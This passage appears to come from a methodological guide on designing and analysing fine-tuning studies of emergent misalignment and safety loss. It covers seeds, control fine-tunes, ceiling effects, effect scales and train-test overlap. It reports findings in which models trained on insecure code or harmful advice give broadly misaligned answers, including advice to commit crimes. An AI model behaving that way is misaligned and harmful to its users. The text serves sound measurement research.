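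The easiest way to get extra training sets is to split a larger collection, for instance dividing 1,000 examples into five sets of 200. The sets should not overlap, because shared examples make the results look more alike than they would be with new data. A better method is to write or generate new examples from the same instructions. Both methods keep the tendencies of the original author or language model. To find out whether those tendencies matter, the researcher has to give the same instructions to other people or models.

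Some recent studies have varied the data in at least one of these ways. Liu and colleagues used fresh draws, ten separate sets of harmful answers, although in prompts and not for fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues changed both the order of the examples and the subset drawn from the pool with each seed, so their error bars include some variation from the data. They also trained models to respond safely using four datasets of increasing diversity, from answers built on one fixed template to answers in varied styles. The more diverse datasets produced safer models. When they then trained the models on unsafe or unrelated text, those trained on the less diverse datasets lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety level. Two sets of safe answers to harmful requests can therefore have different effects if the wording is more varied in one than in the other.

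The topic of the examples matters as well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the same 168 prompts to test models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. The financial advice may be more harmful, but with one model per topic, its higher rate could also come from the seed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 post, reports that bad-advice datasets produced the effect in all nine open models tested. Insecure code produced it consistently in only 2 of the 12 models Schreiber and Goldstein tested. The two studies also used different models and tests, but the contrast suggests that "narrow bad data causes broad misalignment" is too general a claim to test with one dataset.

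*Assert, Don't Describe*, a post that LessWrong's automated filter rejected, reports a study of how ten features of writing about animals, such as hedging or moral vocabulary, affect a model's values. For each feature, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small organisation, wrote 100 passages with the feature and 100 matching passages without it, then trained two models on each set with five seeds, for a total of 200 runs. This is an unusually thorough check on the seed. But every run for a given feature used the same 100 pairs, so the results cannot show whether another author's hedged passages, for example, would have the same effect.

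The organisation had already seen how unstable small sets can be when it estimated the influence of individual passages while expanding the data from 100 pairs to 1,000. The estimates shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. According to the post, the paired passages were so similar that noise from the training order obscured the differences between them.

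### Steps, epochs and learning rate

The number of steps, or changes to the weights, in a training run is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Fraser and colleagues used batches of 64, so one epoch took 229 steps, but with 200 examples it would take only four. A researcher with so few examples usually has to repeat them for many epochs, use smaller batches or raise the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Too little training leaves the model almost unchanged, while too much can make it memorise the examples and lose other abilities. These settings therefore determine much of the result when the dataset is small.

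Studies disagree about whether more epochs make a model less safe. Fraser and colleagues cite one earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between the first and fifth epochs and another in which it tended to rise. In their own experiment, it rose or stayed at its elevated level. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, found that safety generally got worse during the first two epochs and then improved, so testing only after the second epoch would have shown more harm than testing only after the fifth.

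These settings can also distort comparisons between datasets. As Fraser and colleagues point out, if one set is larger and both get the same number of epochs, the model trained on the larger set goes through more steps. Any difference in results could then come from the content or from the extra steps. The researcher could instead compare 1,000 examples seen once with 200 examples seen five times, which keeps the number of steps equal but repeats the smaller set more. Since matching either steps or epochs leaves the other unequal, it is best to try both and to repeat the comparison at two or three learning rates. If a conclusion holds at only one setting, the researcher should say which one.

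Another option is to compare models with similar training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. In that experiment, misalignment depended more on how thoroughly the model had learned the bad examples than on the schedule used. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping results suggest otherwise, since some of their models had learned most of the coding task before any misalignment became detectable. Reporting both the loss and the misalignment rate at several checkpoints lets readers see which pattern a new study follows.

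### Control fine-tunes

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model measures the total effect of the training, including the effects of the questions, the format and length of the answers, and the training process itself. To attribute a change to one feature, such as insecure code, the researcher needs a control fine-tune without that feature. A good control uses the same questions and format with neutral answers of similar length, runs for the same number of steps, and changes the model by a similar amount overall.

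*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained insecure-code and secure-code versions of four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, using the same settings for both versions of each model. It trained all the weights of the OpenAI models but used LoRA for the Qwen models, so comparisons within each model are more reliable than comparisons between the two families.

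Nadaf also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, which caused no similar misalignment in the original GPT-4o experiment. After 180 steps, two such runs had misalignment rates of 6.25% and 7.25%, higher than all three runs on ordinary insecure code. Five runs can be split into groups of two and three in only ten ways, so the p-value for this comparison cannot go below 0.1, and the intervals for the individual runs are wide. The result does not show that the teaching version is worse, but these runs provide no evidence that the user's purpose protected the model.

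A single control may also be unrepresentative, since its neutral examples are a sample too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses several controls. It counts misalignment as having emerged only if the model chooses misaligned answers significantly more often than before training and the increase exceeds what fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers produces. The second condition matters because, with enough test questions, even the small shifts from harmless training will be statistically significant.

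Fraser and colleagues used a different control to test whether the training process itself made their models less safe. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then trained that model on its own answers, again with five seeds. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than at the start, but further training made it slightly less safe. The researchers concluded that new content caused most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

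The experiment largely rules out a fault in the software or in the compressed, 4-bit form of the weights, since both conditions used them. But it does not separate the effect of the answers' content from the effect of how much they change the model. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the training signal for each word is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and those in the training text. If the training text is sampled from the model's own predictions, this difference is zero on average, so training barely pushes the weights in any direction. The human-written answers differed in content and were also much further from what the model would usually write, so any equally unfamiliar text might have done the same damage.

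To test that, the researcher could add a control with harmless answers from another source and check that it changes the model by a similar amount. The loss before training measures how unfamiliar the answers are, and the control in the forum study of scatological answers fell short on this measure. The size of the change in the weights, or in the model's predictions on unrelated text, measures how much the training altered the model. These measures are imperfect because two changes of the same size can go in very different directions. If the control roughly matches on all of them and the effect is still much larger in the treated models, the amount of change probably doesn't explain the effect.

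The controls need as many runs as the models under study, since noise in either group affects the difference. In the invented study, the researcher could write six sets of 200 conversations, write a neutral version of each set in which the assistant answers the same users without correcting itself, and train once on each of the 12 sets. Both sets in a pair share the same questions, so comparing them removes much of the variation between topics. If all six differences have the same sign, the p-value is 0.03.

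### Comparing safety at equal capability

Researchers who study the safety of fine-tuning often choose the number of epochs and the learning rate with no practical goal in mind. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that this makes results arbitrary. They give the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning. The papers that introduced these methods differ in the layers trained, the training settings, and the questions and judges used to measure safety, so readers can't tell from them which method is better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings that make the model best at its intended task and assessing safety at those settings, because a developer would use them.

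They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, four of which had answers that software could check. For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA configurations over five epochs, then tested safety with 1,840 prompts from existing collections. Accuracy was generally highest at the final epoch. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, though they had looked less safe earlier. A study that stopped after one epoch would have reported safety damage in a model that few developers would have released.

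Comparing models at equal capability also changes the conclusion about SafeLoRA, which removes parts of the weight changes that conflict with the original safety training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and science questions, using the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful responses | Science: accuracy | Science: harmful responses |
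|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On mathematics, the safest version of SafeLoRA lost most of what the model had learned, so its rate of harmful responses is low partly because the model barely changed. The most accurate version is a fairer comparison with ordinary LoRA. It was nearly as accurate and gave less than half as many harmful responses, which is good evidence for SafeLoRA on this task. On science, the most accurate version was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA.

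Those differences are too large to be explained by the choice of 1,840 prompts, but the error bands in the study show variation across LoRA configurations, not seeds. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. The researchers also picked the safest version using the same harmfulness scores they then reported, which makes it look somewhat safer than it would on new prompts.

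Measuring capability can also show that a safety score is meaningless. After Qwen-4B learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, its rate of harmful responses appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. But it often answered the safety prompts with single letters too, and the judge labelled many of these as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, alongside safety scores, because high values can indicate incoherent responses.

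The proposal suits developers better than researchers who train models to misbehave on purpose, since writing insecure code is not a useful capability to preserve. These researchers can instead compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well, such as those that write insecure code equally often on new programming requests. Models with equal scores can still differ in how long they trained. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models quickly reached high accuracy on the easier tasks, and after that, two models with the same accuracy may have trained for very different numbers of steps.

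## Compare starting models that already score near the top

Models are also hard to compare when they start at different levels of safety. Suppose the starting model in the invented study had disclosed its mistake on 36 of the 40 items instead of 30. Fine-tuning could then have improved the model's response on at most four items. Even if it improved all four and made no others worse, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125, so no improvement could have been significant.

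### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling effect when the starting model scores so close to the maximum that it has little room to improve. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) explains that scores bunch together near the limit, so even a large change in the underlying trait barely moves them. The distribution of scores also becomes narrower and skewed, which can make standard statistical tests unreliable. In the paper's simulations, ceiling effects hid real effects and real differences between effects. As the ceiling effect grew stronger, some estimates became both more biased and more certain.

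When a model already scores near the top, a test can miss improvements but still detect declines. In the example, 36 items could still get worse, and six declines would be enough for a significant result. A researcher who tried many fine-tuning sets on this model might find several that harmed its alignment and none that improved it, even if both kinds were equally common.

The opposite problem is a floor effect, where bad behaviour is already so rare that a study can't show a reduction. Suppose a model trained on insecure code gives misaligned responses to 2 of 40 items. Even if a precaution prevented both, the p-value would be 0.5.

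Adding items helps, but slowly. A study needs about 155 items to detect the halving of a 10% misalignment rate and about 780 to detect the halving of a 2% rate. These figures come from the planning formula for paired comparisons and assume the best case, in which no item gets worse.

Ceilings also make equivalence too easy to show. A model that is already 97% aligned can improve by only 3 points. With enough items, researchers using a 5-point equivalence bound would conclude that a training set made no meaningful difference, even if it removed every failure.

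### Points, odds and shares

Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's aligned rate from 60% to 80% and another's from 95% to 98%. Which model improved more depends on the measure:

| Measure | 60% to 80% | 95% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 | 3 |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Relative cut in failures | 50% | 60% |
| Share of the gap to a 99% reference closed | 51% | 75% |

Percentage points measure the change users will notice. Per 1,000 requests, the first model gives 200 fewer bad responses after fine-tuning, and the second gives 30 fewer. But points are a poor way to rank training methods tested on different starting models, because the second model could have gained at most 5 points.

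The odds are the aligned rate divided by the misaligned rate. In the first model, they rise from 60/40, or 1.5, to 80/20, or 4, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. The odds ratio makes sense if each model has an underlying tendency that training shifts by a fixed amount. Equal steps in the logarithm of the odds take the aligned rate from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so each step adds fewer percentage points than the last. *Discourse on measurement* gives a similar example from psychology, where equal changes in the strength of a memory produce unequal changes in the probability of recalling it.

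Nobody has shown that alignment training works this way, so equal odds ratios do not prove equal effects. Readers also tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. The first model's odds ratio is 2.7, but its aligned rate rose by only a third. Near 0% or 100%, a large odds ratio can describe a small change. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% has an odds ratio of about 10 but prevents only nine bad responses in 10,000.

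The relative cut in failures shows how much of the remaining problem the training removed. It doesn't show how big the problem was, since a fall from two failures per million to one is also a 50% cut. The size of a relative change also depends on whether the researcher counts failures or aligned responses. The second model's failures fell by 60%, but its aligned responses rose by only 3%.

The share of the gap closed is the gain divided by the distance from the starting score to a target. It equals the relative cut in failures if the target is 100%, but not if the target is something else, such as a better model's score. The share becomes unstable near the top because the distance is small and uncertain. If the starting model fails two of 40 items, correcting one closes half the gap to 100%. If it happens to fail only one, the same correction closes the whole gap, and if it fails none, the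 share is undefined. A loss can also be larger than the gap, so going from one failure to three gives a share of −200%. An average of these shares across several models can depend mostly on the models with the fewest failures.

Two effects can look equal in percentage points but different as ratios, or the reverse. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages. They then measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the training language. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by 42 points on the English requests (from 30.2% to 72.0%) and by 43 points on the Portuguese ones (from 17.7% to 60.3%), which are 2.4-fold and 3.4-fold increases.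 After training on Hindi, compliance rose about 2.5-fold in both languages, but by 47 points in English and 25 in Hindi. Hawkins and colleagues use ratios to argue that fine-tuning in other languages amplifies the effect on safety. They note that compliance in those languages usually starts lower, which makes the ratios larger for the same rise in points.

Percentage points are usually the best measure for deciding whether to release a model, and odds ratios are a reasonable default for comparing models with different starting rates. Either way, researchers should publish the rates before and after training so that readers can calculate the other measures.

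### Do more aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein report that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60 (p = 0.002).

The difficulty is that the change is the final score minus the starting score, so the starting score is part of both quantities in the correlation. If a model happens to score too high on the first test, its starting score is too high and its later fall looks too large. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change score is always correlated with its baseline, usually negatively. If scores before and after are equally spread out, the correlation is

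−√((1 − c)/2)

where c is the correlation between the scores before and after. This is a special case of a formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery from stroke. If the two sets of scores are unrelated random numbers, c is 0 and the correlation is −0.71, stronger than the one Schreiber and Goldstein found. A value of 0.28 for c gives −0.60.

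Medical researchers have made this mistake. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high blood pressure, but the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analyses.

Limited room to fall produces the same pattern without measurement error. A model that starts near the bottom of the scale cannot fall far. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that models differed in safety before training on harmful data but became similarly unsafe afterwards. If every model ended at exactly the same score, the correlation between starting score and change would be −1, because models with higher starting scores had further to fall.

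One of Schreiber and Goldstein's own results gives a reason for doubt, because the starting score did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model (correlation −0.15, p-value 0.50). They suggest that highly aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. But this gap is calculated without the starting score, so a correlation that came only from the shared score would also disappear. The two results can't separate these explanations. The correlation with the gap is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.53 to 0.28.

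Both p-values are consistent with a sample of 23, the number of combinations of model and seed, but there were only 12 models. Two runs of one model share a starting point, so they are not independent tests of whether the starting point matters. With 12 observations, a correlation of −0.60 has a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein still got −0.60 after controlling for model size, but that doesn't remove the starting score from the calculation of the change.

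Measurement error can exaggerate the fall when a model's starting responses are unusually lucky. A researcher could fairly easily prevent this by randomly splitting the 240 prompts in half, using one half to measure the starting score and the other to measure the change. Noise in the starting score would still weaken the correlation, so the result would err towards zero.

A method by Blomqvist, which Chiolero and colleagues recommend when there are only two measurements, corrects the slope of a line fitted to change against starting score:

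corrected slope = (observed slope + k)/(1 − k)

Here k is the share of the variance in starting scores that comes from measurement error. If k is 0.2 and the observed slope is −0.2, the corrected slope is zero. Chiolero and colleagues tested this correction on simulated data for the weight relative to height of 500 children at ages 5 and 10. The true correlation between starting value and change was 0.6. The uncorrected correlation was too low in every scenario, while Blomqvist's method was right on average as long as k was accurate. Estimating k is easier for language models than for children, because a researcher can test the same unchanged model many times. The estimate should also include noise from the choice of prompts.

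Neither method corrects for the weaker models' limited room to fall. To address this, the researcher could repeat the analysis using log-odds and add prompts on which those models can fall further. The researcher could also check the secure-code models. If their losses are just as closely related to the starting score, the pattern is not specific to insecure code. Until someone does these analyses, the evidence that better alignment makes a model more fragile is weak.

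### The ARENA realignment result

Ceilings also make it harder to tell whether good examples can make a model more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* describes a 2025 project by Tennant, Timm and colleagues at ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers. They noted that fine-tuning on secure code had not made the models in the original emergent misalignment study noticeably more aligned. They suggested that the models had already had so much alignment training that any further gain was small.

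Their own results had the same ambiguity. They trained GPT-4o on 3,000 insecure-code examples marked with one tag and 3,000 secure-code examples marked with another. Adding the first tag to a question produced misaligned answers, but adding the second did not improve alignment. They also made Llama-3.1-8B misaligned by training it on dangerous medical advice, then trained it on 1,600 optimistic questions and answers about the future of AI. Misalignment returned to about its original level. When they used insecure code for the first stage, Llama barely became misaligned, so the optimistic examples had almost no misalignment to reverse.

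In its replication of the GPT-4o experiment, the project asked each of the eight original questions 30 times after a single training run. A commenter pointed out that the recovery might have nothing to do with optimism, since further training on any unrelated text could have overwritten the bad medical training. The project had no control fine-tune to rule this out.

Scores on easy questions will barely change if the model was already aligned or if the method does not work. Suppose fine-tuning on secure code triples the odds of an aligned response. A model that starts at 98% aligned would rise to 99.3%, and a study with one response per item would need roughly 1,200 items to detect the change with 80% power. On items where the model starts at 50%, the same effect would raise its aligned rate to 75%, and about 60 items would be enough. The ARENA researchers had no harder items, so they could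 not tell whether the model was already aligned or the method did not work.

Psychologists had a similar argument over a 2008 study by Schnall, which found that people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference. Schnall blamed a ceiling effect, because many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating. One of the many re-analyses described by Šimkovic and Träuble simulated the replication with the original effect built in and ratings bunched near the top. The simulated replication still had 70% to 84% power, which weakens the ceiling explanation. Alignment researchers could run the same kind of simulation before using a ceiling to explain a null result.

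In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o results, the starting model already refused 99.0% of harmful requests on one test, and the model fine-tuned on secure code scored the same. On a test of deception, the starting model's accuracy was only 51.4% and the secure-code model's was 50.0%. A ceiling can't explain that result, because there was plenty of room for improvement. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.0%. Secure code may therefore improve some kinds of behaviour and not others, but these results cover only one starting model.

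### The same data can have opposite effects

Hawkins and colleagues trained each starting model with three seeds and averaged the results. This table shows compliance with harmful English requests before and after training on the same 1,000 harmless English examples:

| Starting model | Before | After | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | +35.3 | 4.4 |
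| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | +3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | −13.4 | 0.5 |

Gemma and Llama started at similar rates, so neither the choice of scale nor limited room to change can explain why Gemma changed so much more. The choice of scale also cannot explain why Gemma and Qwen moved in opposite directions, because rescaling cannot reverse a change. Qwen's lower compliance may not mean that it became safer, because it also complied less often with harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its quality had declined. Model size mattered too, as the larger Gemma-3-4B barely changed on this test.

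Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar contrast. Benign fine-tuning made Llama-3.2-1B more harmful on average, but it made Qwen-4B, which started with a high rate of harmful responses, safer. These two cases are poor evidence that fine-tuning generally helps models that start out less safe, because a model with a high harmful rate has more room to improve and less room to get worse.

Attempts to protect models also have mixed results. *DataRx* (2026) tested the common precaution of mixing safety examples into ordinary training data. Some safety datasets helped substantially with certain combinations of model and task, while others did little or made the model less safe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Gemma2 resisted misalignment from ordinary fine-tuning on example answers but not from training on preferences between answers. A claim that a model is robust therefore has to specify the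 training method.

The effect can also vary by topic. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models and compared them with the originals on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge scored each response from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Within the same category, some versions had become safer and others riskier. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers counted any average shift of 0.08 or more as a change. The political persuasion category had only 20 requests, so a single response scored two points higher would have been enough to label a model riskier. A single response matters much less in the violence category, which had 327 requests.

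Changing the seed can even reverse the direction of an effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.3-70B on insecure and secure code, the insecure version was 0.33 points less aligned than the secure version with one seed (p-value 0.057) and 0.37 points more aligned with the other (p-value 0.038). A researcher with one run per model could have mistaken such a reversal for a difference between starting models.

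### Harder items and interaction tests

The best remedy for a ceiling is a harder test, ideally one that the starting model passes about half the time. The researcher should not build it from items that the starting model has just failed. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving an aligned response to each of 200 items. It will fail about 40 of them on the first attempt. If the researcher retests only those 40 after fine-tuning, the model will pass about 32 even if the training did nothing, and the aligned rate will seem to have risen from 0% to 80%. To avoid this, the researcher can choose items that other models often fail, then measure the starting model on them. If no suitable model is available, the researcher can select items using the starting model but must discard those responses and collect new ones for the baseline.

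Graded scores can also leave more room for differences to show. A judge that scores honesty from 0 to 10 can distinguish a vague admission of a mistake from a full one, whereas both get the same yes-or-no label. But graded scores can bunch at the top too, as the ratings did in the cleanliness replication. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend statistical models designed for scores with an upper and lower limit. In their simulations, ordinary tests worked best after a transformation suited to the data, such as log odds for some bounded scores.

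Testing several starting models shows whether a result depends on one of them, but two models from different developers differ in much more than their starting scores. Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by training copies of one model on different amounts of harmful data, then giving every copy the same corrective training. The copies would start with different scores but share the same architecture and original training. The results might not apply to models that are naturally less aligned, since misalignment from a short fine-tune may be easier to reverse.

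To claim that training affects two starting models differently, a researcher has to test the difference between the effects, known as an interaction, rather than only testing each effect separately. Suppose one model improves by 16 points and another by 8, each with a standard error of 7. The first improvement is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.25), but the 8-point difference between them has a standard error of 9.9 and a p-value of 0.42, which is almost no evidence that the models responded differently.

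The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the models that rose from 60% to 80% and from 95% to 98% each answered 200 items. Ignoring the pairing of items for simplicity, the 17-point difference between their gains has a p-value of about 0.0004, while the difference between their odds ratios has a p-value of 0.96. Both calculations are correct because the number of aligned responses rose more in the first model, but training changed the odds by nearly the same factor in both. The researcher should choose the scale that fits the claim before seeing the data and report the result on the other scale as well.

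Testing an interaction takes more data than testing a single effect. If the two effects are estimated with equal precision, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times that of either effect. Detecting a difference as big as one of the effects therefore takes twice as many items for each model.

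## Check whether the test resembles the training data

The researcher in the invented study wrote both the 200 training conversations and the 40 test conversations. Although the test conversations are held out, they may share phrasing, layout and subject with the training conversations, so a model could do well on them by learning something much narrower than honesty. Adding more test conversations of the same kind would not fix this.

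### Five kinds of overlap

| Overlap | Example in the invented study | What an improvement can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate item | The same conversation is in both sets | The model can reproduce an answer from training |
| Paraphrase | Both sets have the same mistake about the same train timetable, in different words | The model recognises that case when the wording changes |
| Template or format | In both sets, the user asks for a calculation and then thanks the assistant | The model admits mistakes in conversations with that structure |
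| Author or style | One language model wrote both sets | The model admits mistakes in text with that author's habits |
| Subject | Both sets are about arithmetic | The model admits mistakes about arithmetic |

These overlaps often occur together. A language model that writes the training and test sets from one instruction tends to repeat the same phrasing, layout and subjects. The researcher can easily delete duplicates from the test and recalculate the result. The other kinds of overlap are a problem only if the claim is broader than the test. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model to handle refund requests, it should test the model on new refund requests in the usual format.

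Shared authorship is the least obvious kind of resemblance, and it can matter in training as well as testing. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model picked up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. To rule this out, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* added two human-written datasets. Both used the same chemistry questions from an online forum, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more, so the effect does not require training data from a language model.

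Testing several models on answers written by one of them does not always distort the comparison. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured how far fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice shifted a model's preference towards a fixed set of misaligned answers. The medical model had written those answers, which might have inflated its shift, but its average shift on the 50 main pairs was 0.45, compared with 0.47 for the finance model and 0.41 for the sports model.

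### How to detect overlap

Text matching finds duplicates between the training and test sets. The researcher converts both sets to lower case, removes punctuation, and searches for identical items and long runs of shared words. With 200 training and 40 test conversations, a computer can compare all 8,000 pairs in moments.

Finding paraphrases requires comparing texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, the researcher finds the training item with the most similar list, called its nearest neighbour. The researcher then has to read the two side by side, because a shared format alone can produce a high similarity score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to search large collections of training text for copies of test questions, then had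 a language model check a sample of the closest matches. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found many exact duplicates and a few paraphrases. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type.

No particular similarity score shows that a test is different enough from the training data, but the similarity of the training items to each other is a useful baseline. If the test items are about as close to the training items as those are to one another, the test measures performance on the same kind of item the model was trained on. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, made this comparison using a model's internal activations instead of embeddings. Their training and test questions were nearly as similar to each other as the training questions were among themselves, and much more similar than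 questions from two unrelated collections.

A researcher can check for a shared format or style by training a classifier to predict whether an item came from the test or the training data, then measuring its accuracy on items it has not seen. If the two sets are the same size, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, so the test probably resembles the training data closely. High accuracy is less informative, because the classifier may be using something trivial such as length. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise for small sets. If the classifier gets 40 of 80 items right, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 61%.

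*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, which barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words. Accuracy was 59.8% for distinguishing four sizes of one Qwen model, where guessing would give 25%. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that the traces a model leaves in its text weaken after paraphrasing but remain detectable, even between LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Asking a language model to reword a test it wrote will therefore probably not remove its style. It is more reliable to record who or what wrote each item and to get a second test from a different author.

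The way researchers divide their data can also create overlap. Suppose a language model writes 12 conversations from each of 20 templates, and the researcher picks 40 of the 240 at random as the test. Almost every test item will then have several others from the same template in the fine-tuning set. To avoid this, the researcher can hold out whole templates or whole sources, such as all the items by one author, but this reduces the effective sample size. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 between mathematics problems from one template. At that correlation, 48 items from four held-out templates would provide about as much information as five independent items.

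### The dispute over bad advice

Turner and colleagues (2025) created the bad-advice datasets that misaligned all nine open models tested, because they wanted a stronger effect to study than the one from insecure code. In the original experiments, the most affected open model, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned responses 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time after training on insecure code. The ordinary chat version of the model did not become misaligned. When Turner and colleagues instead trained the chat version on harmful answers to innocent questions about medicine, finance and extreme sports, it gave misaligned responses 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time.

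In an online discussion of these results, a critic objected that the new training data were much closer to the test than insecure code is. A model trained on insecure code has to generalize from programming to ordinary conversation, whereas a model trained on bad advice is given open-ended English questions about what to do in both training and the test. The critic saw evidence that misalignment spreads weakly from one kind of task to another and more strongly across subjects within the task of giving advice, but thought neither result justified calling the misalignment broad.

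The authors replied that this was partly a question of definitions. By "domain" they meant a subject, and they considered it a big step from recommending the wrong vitamin to telling users to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband, even though both are advice. They had also checked for overlap in subject by having judges score how much each response was about medicine, finance, sport or code. After training on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned responses were not about sport.

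The subject check matters especially for the finance data because one of the eight standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky investment advice may simply give more of it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts a response as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. This solves the problem of shared subjects but doesn't address the objection about format.

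### What experiment would decide it?

A researcher could write each harmful lesson twice, once as advice and once as code, train separate models on the two versions, and test every model on questions in both formats. If the damage depends on the match between training and test, each version should do the most damage on the test that shares its format. If advice simply teaches bad behaviour more effectively, the advice version should do more damage on both tests.

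In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) carried out the training half of this experiment. They rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice, then tested the trained models with the standard questions. Training data in code format produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the same content in conversational format. But they did not test the models in code format, so the result fits both explanations.

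The rewriting may also have changed more than the format. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original answer is code with a flawed security check. The version rewritten as advice has the same flaw but adds the false claim that fixing it is unnecessary. That claim could make the example more harmful in any format.

Other studies provide some of the missing half. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixtures containing insecure code looked aligned on ordinary questions but not when they had to answer in Python format, as the matching explanation predicts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found the opposite in models trained on several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice. These models were usually more misaligned on plain questions than on versions that used a template or JSON, a structured data format. This also fits the matching explanation, but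 the two studies used different models and data, so together they are weaker evidence than one experiment with all four combinations.

Askin and colleagues varied the subject and the task separately, using only ordinary language. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate prompts for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested every model on all 12. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training. Training on either advice or tutoring also strongly affected the other, perhaps because both can tell the user directly what to do.

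Some tasks leave more room for harm than others. It is hard to write a harmful but coherent summary of a mathematical passage, so a low misalignment rate on summaries does not necessarily mean that little misalignment spread to them. The fair comparison keeps the test task fixed and changes the training task. Askin and colleagues' results still hold under this comparison, since models trained on harmful tutoring were considerably more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models trained on harmful critiques.

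The critic was therefore probably right that a shared task or format explains much of the increase over insecure code. The spread to new subjects is still real, and Askin and colleagues also found some spread to other tasks.

### Code training compared with medical training

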